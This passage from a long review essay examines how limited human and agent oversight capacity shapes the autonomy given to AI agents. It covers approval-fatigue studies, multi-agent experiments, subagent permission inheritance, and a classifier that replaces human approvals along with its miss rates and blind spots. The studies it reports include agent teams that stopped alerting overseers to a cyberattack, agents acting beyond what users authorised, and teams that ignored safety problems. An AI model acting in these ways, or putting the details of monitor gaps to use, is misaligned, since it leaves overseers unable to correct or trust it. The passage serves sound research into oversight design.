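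The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

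Yan's data don't show why this group approved so much, though written rules may have made people feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of those who approved every action, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Participants also weren't risking their own money or private messages.

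Participants with automated review saw eight fewer prompts than those who approved everything and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they blocked no more overreach. The eight prompts they didn't see were all for necessary actions and probably quick to answer, which could explain the longer average. Nobody in the study was overloaded, since even 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes.

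People may grant lasting permission more readily when they can limit it narrowly. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Options, Not Clicks*. An ordinary "always allow" for a search tool lets the agent search any folder from then on. Their system can limit the permission to one folder, so the agent has to ask again before searching elsewhere.

Sixteen people used both kinds of prompt on a fixed set of tasks. They chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions when they could limit the permission and in 13.3 percent when they couldn't. Each limited permission covered a smaller range of actions. The system let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions proceed under permissions that people had already given. The comparison didn't count errors, so it can't show whether participants set the right limits.

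Before the experiment, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. By their own account, then, most of them granted more latitude to get rid of requests, though it is unclear whether they lacked time or just patience.

### What happens as requests multiply

A test of oversight bandwidth has to vary the number of requests, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of that number. Dissanayake and colleagues gave everyone six tasks, Hossain and colleagues gave everyone 12 decisions, and Li and colleagues also held the number of tasks fixed. Yan's groups saw different numbers of prompts, but they also made their decisions at different times and in different ways. The fatigue curve in *Oversight Has a Capacity* comes from a simulation. The best measurements come from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with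 reminders and warnings.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software had shown the clinicians almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders they received.

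Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 16 percent, compared with 27 percent for those below it. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate, so two more would correspond to roughly half the rate (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

If that relationship were causal and held at every level, extra reminders would eventually reduce the total number accepted. With n reminders per visit, the total would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is highest at three. Compared with three reminders, four would lower the total by about 7 percent and six by about 31 percent. An overseer who asked an agent to check in more often could then catch fewer errors.

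There are good reasons to doubt that the number of reminders alone lowered acceptance. Ancker and colleagues thought it likely that sicker patients would trigger more alerts, and about a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10 percent drop in acceptance. Clinicians may have been ignoring reminders because they were uninformative, in which case an agent that asked the same number of useful questions would be ignored less. Oddly, clinicians who received more warnings about drugs accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects something they didn't measure.

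Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year were just as likely to accept a reminder. This seems to count against the idea that busy people review less carefully, though annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed each visit was. The study also found no general decline in responses to six new reminders over time, so any fatigue did not come simply from seeing the same message for months. Reviewers of agents' code may behave differently. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though better code could explain this.

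Other medical evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86 percent afterward. They also cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41 percent. But a review they cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

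Medical alerts are an imperfect guide to agent approvals. Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they caught errors, and dismissing a reminder is often correct. Inattention also leads to opposite responses in the two settings, because clinicians who have stopped reading dismiss the warning, while developers who have stopped reading approve the request. In both cases, the action already under way continues.

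*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable patient monitors, found 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led hospital staff to ignore alarms that might have been real, and the resulting fatigue sometimes led them to disable or avoid alarms. Turning off an alarm is much like switching an agent to auto-approve, so these cases are better evidence than the acceptance rates that overload leads people to give up a check deliberately.

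A company could run the missing experiment on its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that working with agents erodes people's ability to oversee them, suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Reid and colleagues propose a similar test, which would have people establish the right answers with ample time and then compare those answers with what overseers catch under a normal workload. If the company also randomly varied the number of requests per reviewer, the catch rate at each workload would measure oversight bandwidth directly. If reviewers could change the agents' permissions, the test would also show whether busier reviewers grant more autonomy or just read less.

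## Experiments with agents that direct other agents

An orchestrator also has to divide its attention, often among more subagents than a person could follow. Crandall and Cummings found that people with larger robot teams corrected each robot less often, and an orchestrator short of capacity might do the same with its subagents. None of the experiments described here varied the orchestrator's capacity and measured how much latitude it gave, so none tested this directly.

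A direct test would give one model the same task and subagents, with a context window of 32,000 tokens in some runs and 500,000 in others. Researchers would record which tools and files the orchestrator allowed each subagent, how closely it specified the method, and how often it inspected unfinished work. Existing experiments instead varied factors such as team size, the instructions or the presence of a leader. They show how orchestrators with many subagents behave, and that delegation can change for reasons other than limited oversight capacity.

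### The cost of looking

Subagents' summaries normally omit the steps behind a result. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes one coding session in which an orchestrator looked at those steps. While four subagents worked on a codebase, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. Its tool fetched a subagent's complete transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. A second check also fetched a complete transcript of that size.

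Each transcript then stayed in the orchestrator's context and was part of the input on every later turn. If a transcript has 40,000 tokens and the session lasts another 50 turns, it adds 2 million tokens of input in total, compared with 50,000 for a 1,000-token summary. An early check therefore adds more input than a late one, whereas the deliberation cost in the reinforcement learning models is charged only once. Storing processed text can reduce the computation needed for the repeated input, but Garg worries more that the irrelevant material distracts the model.

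The orchestrator estimated that these checks cost more than its four subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no cost figures for individual calls and treats the ranking as the orchestrator's own account. Because the ranking comes from only one session, it is a hypothesis about where costs arise.

Garg responded by instructing the orchestrator, in later sessions, not to poll running subagents about questions it could already answer or fetch a full transcript to answer a small question. The orchestrator was also told to prefer two to four subagents at a time. Because one subagent had temporarily shelved changes while others were writing files, it was told to forbid subagents from running commands that affect the whole repository. Under these instructions, subagents could work longer without inspection but had fewer permissions. Allowing them to work longer uninspected is close to scarcity-driven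 delegation, except that a person, rather than the orchestrator, chose to do it.

Another proposed rule would have made the orchestrator ask for approval before launching any subagents. Garg dropped it, expecting to soon start approving the requests without thinking about them.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured the cost of whole teams, but not of checking alone. It compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and their scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

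### A hierarchy that emerged in training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One copy of the model, the chief executive, acts as the orchestrator and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. It chooses their roles and tools and can dismiss them. The agents share files and a message board, and any of them can read a teammate's full transcript, so the orchestrator doesn't have to rely on summaries.

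Reading still uses up context. When an agent's window reached about 115,000 tokens, the software kept roughly the latest 33,000 and replaced the other 82,000 or so with a summary of at most 12,000, about a seventh of the original length.

The researchers rewarded each team for its joint result without estimating each agent's contribution. A deadline made parallel work worthwhile. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their allowance, so the number of hires doesn't show how willing the orchestrator was to delegate.

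Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the orchestrator. Later, the orchestrator often hired a lead engineer, and the other specialists built on that engineer's work. In 15 software-building environments, lead engineers made up about 1 percent of hires during the first 80 of 200 training steps and 11 percent by the end. In a separate evaluation on long research and engineering tasks, the share of job titles containing "lead" rose from about 2 percent to 8.2 percent.

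When a team of specialists had a lead, the orchestrator opened the other specialists' transcripts 89 percent less than in comparable teams without one. It opened the lead's transcript 25 times as often as another specialist's. In one team working on a chess program, the lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed, sorted the remaining failures into three groups and named the teammate working on each. An orchestrator that has read such a report has little need to open those three teammates' transcripts as well.

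This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing an orchestrator loosen its control. But the specialists may not have been supervised less overall, because they sent their work to the lead and agents increasingly reviewed one another. The share of teams with at least one review between agents rose from 40 to 67 percent over training. The lead was not a full-time supervisor, however. It spent 6.5 percent of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the other specialists, and made twice as many building calls as a typical teammate.

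Zarov and colleagues connect the hierarchy to the cost of communication. Let n be the number of agents and c the fraction of an agent's time that one line of communication takes up. If everybody talks to everybody, the team spends this share of its time on coordination:

c(n − 1)

If communication follows a reporting tree, the share is

2c(n − 1)/n

which never exceeds 2c, however large the team. The measured share was 12 percent for an orchestrator with one specialist. Setting c to 0.12 to match, the formulas predict 96 percent for nine agents who all talk to each other and 21 percent for a tree. The measured share for nine agents was 30 percent, much closer to the tree.

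Scarce attention is a reasonable explanation for the hierarchy, but the experiment can't confirm it. The orchestrator's window stayed the same size while the deadline grew from two hours to just over five, which gave each team time to produce more work for the orchestrator to follow. The specialists were copies of the same model as the orchestrator, so they improved along with it, and better specialists need less inspection. The model may also have learned from text about human companies to appoint leads, a bias that Zarov and colleagues acknowledge.

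The task also seems to affect how agents organise themselves. Zarov and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in which a hundred agents with only messaging tools formed two tiers to write formal proofs, with about a dozen acting as sub-leads. On a task involving a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, can split a task among up to a hundred subagents. Zarov and colleagues report that its developers trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, because joint training was unstable and made it unclear which agent was responsible for the result. What the orchestrator learns about fixed subagents stays true. This avoids the problem in HIRO, the robot system described earlier, where the upper policy's experience went out of date as the lower policy changed. Fixed subagents would also suit a test of scarcity, since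 any change in how the orchestrator treated them could not be due to improvement in the subagents.

### How instructions change delegation

Ding and colleagues measured whether a main agent delegates at the right times. They annotated each of 166 workplace tasks with an ideal plan and judged that 89 called for subagents and 77 did not. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks that the main agent handled alone. The over-delegation rate is the share of the other 77 for which it used subagents.

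The main agent's context window was the same size in every version of the test, but how readily it delegated depended on the setup. It delegated too rarely when given general-purpose subagents, and too much when its instructions required it to consult a planning agent first. Subagents specialised by type of work, such as financial research or report writing, gave the best balance. Capacity can't explain these differences because it was constant, so anyone comparing two orchestrators has to rule out their instructions before attributing a difference in delegation to scarce capacity.

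Even the best delegation was far from the ideal plan. The overall score multiplies a measure of how well the main agent's assignments matched the plan, F, by a measure of how useful the team was, U:

score = F × U

U is 50 percent when a team does exactly as well as a single agent. The highest score among the practical versions was 24.6 percent. If that team was about as useful as a single agent, its F was about 49 percent, where 100 percent would be a perfect match. Delegating made most open-source models faster and more successful at extra cost, while closed-source models cost more and produced worse results.

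This benchmark provides little evidence about how much autonomy a main agent gives its subagents after delegating to them. Ding and colleagues fixed each subagent's list of tools and stopped every agent after 100 steps or two hours, so the main agent chose which subagents to use and for what, but not how long to let them work on their own.

Delegating more isn't always a sensible response to a full context window. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of arranging agents across 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budget. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, coordination helped less as the single agent became stronger. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites the same experiments as showing that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. Each step in such tasks builds on the one before,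 so a mistake missed at a handover can make all the later steps wrong. An orchestrator that is short of context may still do better to handle sequential tasks itself.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

The largest team in these experiments had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how the team wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

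Anthropic had published a first version in September 2026, which dozens of agents produced under a researcher's direction. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to prove.

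The later team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer it. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access and had its own branch of the code. The agents could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work in a shared database. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

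| | September version | 1,000-agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Who directed the work | A researcher | A lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The lead agent can't account for all of the improvement. The second team also had many more agents, ran on a newer model, and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

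The lead could not have supervised its helpers closely. If it had spent 28.7 hours only on supervision, it would have had 1.7 minutes for each helper. Zarov and colleagues assume a reading speed of 15,000 tokens a second when they estimate how long their own teams take. At that speed, the lead would have needed 37 hours to read everything the team wrote.

But a lead with unlimited time would have had little reason to read the proofs to check them, because Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step and an automatic grader checked whatever the agents submitted. The lead would probably have let the helpers choose how to prove a lemma anyway, so limited oversight capacity doesn't explain that freedom in this case. Extra capacity might have mattered more for work that Lean can't check, such as noticing that two helpers were proving the same thing.

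The helpers had a wide choice of methods but narrow permissions. An automated permission classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team of sixteen agents with no orchestrator. The agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small text file, so that no other agent would start the same one. The agents ran in isolated containers with permission prompts turned off. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

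Carlini put most of the effort into tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. When the agents began to break existing features, Carlini added automatic checks that new code had to pass. On the Linux kernel, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bugs and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had an established compiler, GCC, handle most of the kernel's files, so that any failure had to come from the few files left to the new compiler. The agents could then work on different bugs. In both cases, better automatic checks let the agents continue unattended.

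The compiler had weaknesses its correctness tests did not measure. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, even though one agent's job was to make that code more efficient. Carlini warns that people who see tests pass can easily assume the work is finished.

Easy verification explains the agents' freedom in these two projects at least as well as limited oversight capacity does. Nobody could have read 1.9 million lines of proof in a day, but the proof could be verified without anyone reading it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give a similar team of agents a task that is hard to check and see whether the team still received as much freedom.

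Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The agents had no test for whether the game was enjoyable, and the results were poor, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for people to play. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction.

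The same work includes a more successful search for security flaws in 15 software projects. Forty-five agents chose where to look, reviewed one another's findings and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents assigned to fixed locations found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the assigned locations. Within those locations, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so letting agents choose where to look mainly led them to different flaws.

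### What a designated leader changes

In the game experiment, Anthropic told some groups that one agent was the chief executive and that the others should take assignments from it, but this made little difference. Paliskara and colleagues tested leaders in teams where each agent served a different user and the users had to share a limited resource. They found that the value of a leader depended on what was going wrong in the team.

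In one test, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16.

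Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. This held both when only the lead could change jobs and when every agent could and the lead gave advice, so the benefit did not depend on taking away the other agents' permissions. Part of the benefit probably came from instructing the lead to put the budget where it would do the most good, whereas the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

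With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead outperformed the single agent for 4 and 8 users but not for 16. The lead may have run short of capacity in the largest teams. But the researchers used different scenarios for each team size, so the jobs may explain the difference instead.

In a second test, four agents competed to get software fixes through a shared testing system before a deadline. Giving them a lead and a stated order of priority raised results to 97 percent of the best possible, from 81 percent for Opus 5 and 78 percent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order of priority. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues used no lead and gave every agent firmer instructions on booking urgent patients. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of a single agent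 handling every call.

Giving one agent sole authority to place group food orders and bookings barely helped. In reruns of cases where the team had ignored a user's request, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 47 percent of the time when only a lead could place the order, compared with 46 percent when nothing was changed. The agent placing the order often had an unread message containing the request. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73 percent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lead had formal authority but lacked the information to use it well.

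Leaders can also affect whether anybody looks for dangers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on jobs such as building software to prioritise patients with possible sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety problems in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a written safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. A specification should suit an orchestrator with little capacity to spare, because the orchestrator can write it once instead of reviewing every subagent.

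A team may also stop reporting problems to people. Zarov and colleagues ran their model 300 times through a scenario in which the agents could take control from a human committee, and the agents never did. Early in training, every team reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the halfway point on, at most 7 percent reported to either the inspector or the committee. In a scenario about a cyberattack, the share of teams that alerted the people running the evaluation fell from 77 percent to zero. Reporting of a falsified safety document also fell, but later largely recovered.

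Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. In their reasoning, the agents usually still recognised the problem. A person overseeing such a team would receive fewer reports and have more free time, and could easily take the silence as a reason to give the agents more autonomy.

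## How current agent frameworks pass permissions to subagents

In most of the experiments with agent teams, researchers decided what the agents were allowed to do, while in commercial tools, designers choose the defaults and users adjust them. The documentation for these tools is sometimes out of date. For example, according to the third-party guide claudefa.st, Anthropic's documentation still described subagents as unable to start their own subagents after a release had made this possible.

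### One request, from user to subagent

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to move a shop's website to a new payment library. The main agent acts as orchestrator, sending one subagent to find every use of the old library and another to rewrite the code.

In Claude Code, built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. If the developer has let Claude Code run the tests without asking, these subagents can run them too. A custom subagent gets every tool available to subagents unless its definition lists fewer, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. In a post on a software vendor's blog, *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, Kelly stresses that a developer who leaves the tool list blank has granted the full set.

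Somebody therefore has to choose to narrow a subagent's permissions. Claude Code's built-in subagent for searching code has no editing tools, which suits the first job. For the second job, the developer could define a subagent with a short list of tools, a turn limit and its own copy of the repository.

Subagents inherit permissions more freely than information. A subagent normally starts with the orchestrator's written instructions and the project's standing notes, but not the earlier conversation. If the developer said earlier to leave the refund code alone and the orchestrator doesn't repeat it, the subagent has permission to edit that code and no instruction to avoid it.

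The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final report. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and adds a warning if it finds any. The scan helps keep the orchestrator from following instructions in a report, but it can't detect factual errors.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent starts teammates that can message one another. Agents can't approve one another's requests. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that teammates' permission requests appear in the lead's session, where the user has to answer them. Five teammates can send five streams of requests to one person. For users who get too many, the guide recommends approving common operations before starting the team. Approving them in advance is scarcity-driven delegation, recommended by the designers,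 if the user would otherwise have reviewed those operations.

Teammates also start in the lead's permission mode, with one exception, and the user can change a teammate's mode only after it has started. If the lead runs with permission checks off, its teammates do too, so a risk the developer accepted for one agent applies to the whole team.

In agent teams, Claude Code can approve a teammate's plan without anyone reading it. A teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode can't edit anything until it submits a plan, but Claude Code approves that plan as soon as it arrives. The teammate's later edits and commands still need the usual permissions. In an ordinary session, the user reviews the plan, and may do so more carefully than they review single actions, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission requests.

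### Limits on nesting and numbers

Agent teams have no fixed maximum size, though Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates. Teammates can't start teammates of their own. For subagents built with Anthropic's development kit, Kelly reports default limits of three levels of nesting and 20 subagents at once, with no limit on spending.

The agent OpenClaw allows five levels of nested subagents by default, and each agent can have five active children, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Those two limits alone would permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, all of which would inherit tool rules. Such limits can stop a runaway process, but they aren't based on how much work anyone has time to review.

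### What other tools ask about

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of the systems asked users to approve actions as they came up, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. The table compares four of the systems. The Claude Code entry describes Manual mode, the default at the time.

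| System | When it asks the user | What the user can allow in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before most edits and commands | Particular commands or tools, through "always allow" |
| Codex | When an action would cross the sandbox boundary | A less restrictive sandbox mode |
| Copilot CLI | Before commands | Trusted folders, named tools, a whole session or everything |
| LangGraph | Wherever the developer has placed a pause | Whatever the developer's code permits |

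A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Codex's sandbox has no network access by default. LangGraph is a library for building agents, so the person who writes the application decides when it stops for approval. At each stop, a reviewer can approve, edit or reject the action.

The survey's comparison covers what users allow an agent to do, not what the agent passes to its subagents. It still shows how permissions grow during a session. Each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, a gradual widening that Wang and colleagues call "scope creep." They found only two systems that supported reducing an agent's scope. An agent can therefore keep permissions that a developer granted while busy, even once the developer has time to review its requests.

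Wang and colleagues conclude that no existing type of safeguard provides strong security with little user effort. Approving every action gives strong protection in principle but wears people out. Fixed boundaries take less effort but gradually widen. Written rules can be strict if a program enforces them, but ordinary users mostly write them in plain English and rely on the model to comply.

### Auto mode as a response to approval fatigue

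Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the mode as an answer to approval fatigue and notes that users accepted 93 percent of requests. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that with frequent requests "you can't kick off a large task and walk away." In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

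These explanations are unusually direct evidence that designers saw limited review capacity as a problem and changed the permission system in response. However, they come from a company describing its own product, and people who want to walk away may be impatient rather than short of time.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers by how much harm they could do:

- Reading, searching and anything the user has specifically allowed go ahead at once.
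- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
- Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the launch of a subagent.

Claude Code also suspends any earlier permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Auto mode therefore increases oversight for a developer who had granted blanket access, and reduces it for one who read every request. It also gives agents more latitude by encouraging them to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant.

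The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, or about 850, and the second cleared all but about 40 of those.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive tool results, which keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it directly. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

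The orchestrator's instructions take the place of the user's messages in a subagent's conversation, so anything the orchestrator asked for would look as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore examines the task before the subagent starts, then checks the subagent's actions by the same rules it applies to the orchestrator's. Claude Code ignores any separate permission mode in the subagent's definition, so a developer who wants a more restricted subagent has to limit its tools.

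When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, but with a warning at the top, and decides how to respond to the warning. This review covers the subagent's steps and, unlike the transcripts in Garg's session, doesn't fill the orchestrator's context window.

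Claude Code tells a blocked agent to look for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, which reserves human attention for sessions with repeated trouble. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions. Dangerous actions that the classifier misses do not count towards either limit.

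Originally, if a scripted run had no user to ask, it shut down when it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action is refused and the agent keeps working.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. The classifier enforces these limits, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software summarises a long session. A formal rule that forbids the action is not lost this way.

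### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on the employees' tool calls and on two sets of dangerous actions. One contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
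|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 21 but let through roughly two and a half times as many overeager actions. Like a tired reviewer, the designers accepted more risk in return for fewer interruptions, but they measured the tradeoff first.

The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

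In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a better model can't determine what a user wants if the user never said. They also report that none of the 21 systems compared actions with the user's intent, which seems to conflict with auto mode, whose classifier makes that comparison.

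Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests in a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The 11 percent that auto mode missed doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 17 percent, because the figures come from different tests and an obviously dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than an overeager one.

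The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This comes closer to measuring approval fatigue than the reviewer experiments described earlier, although testers who saw more requests may have differed in other ways. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused harmful requests far more often, but they also saw far more of them.

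Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped little. They caught only 6 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. But they were working in a test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

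Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial examples designed to make it fail. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack agents. None of these attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of that result, because even with permission checks off, the attacks worked only 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models.

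Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated the feature, which could change the result.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. By late November, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. New users therefore give agents this autonomy without choosing to, so a rise in unattended work after August may be weak evidence of how busy users are.

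### Dropping review, automating it and limiting the damage

When a developer turns off permission checks or chooses "always allow" to clear a queue, nothing replaces the developer's review. Auto mode and Auto-review replace it with automated review. A sandbox leaves the action unreviewed but limits the harm it can do.

Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced permission requests in Claude Code by 84 percent. If r, the number of requests per agent in the opening section's time budget, falls by that much, someone who could answer requests from five agents could answer them from 31.

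That calculation covers only permission requests. The developer still has to check whether 31 agents' code is correct, and a sandbox doesn't help with that. A sandboxed command can also still delete the project folder it is working in. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and network access weakens the isolation.

A sandbox may limit the damage from an action that a classifier misses, so designers can also combine the methods, as in the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Read-only subagents are a simpler way to limit damage. If a search subagent can't edit files, its orchestrator has less need to supervise it, though its report may still be wrong.

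Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. In auto mode in a terminal, Claude Code asks the user before running a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered requests, it refuses further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a stricter setting for automated jobs, in which Claude Code refuses any action it would normally ask about. Under these rules, the agent can do less when the user is absent, which leaves some work unfinished.

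Some of Anthropic's teams save human attention without changing agents' permissions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes agents that collect their questions so a person can answer them in one pass, and teams that limit how much work agents do each day to keep the review load manageable. These teams also give an agent more autonomy, one type of task at a time, but they say this is because the agent has repeatedly done that type of task well.

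## Usage records, interviews and failure reports

Users choose how much freedom to give an agent within the limits of its permission settings. Claude Code's logs record their choices, interviews and surveys record their reasons, and public failure reports record some of the consequences. None of these sources measured how much review time each user had, so they can't show directly that a shortage of review time leads users to give agents more freedom. They can make other explanations more or less likely.

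### What Claude Code's logs show

The February 2026 study by Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Claude classified the sessions on questions that required more judgment, such as how complex a task was. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' sessions to check its answers.

| Measure | Starting point | Later or more experienced |
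|---|---|---|
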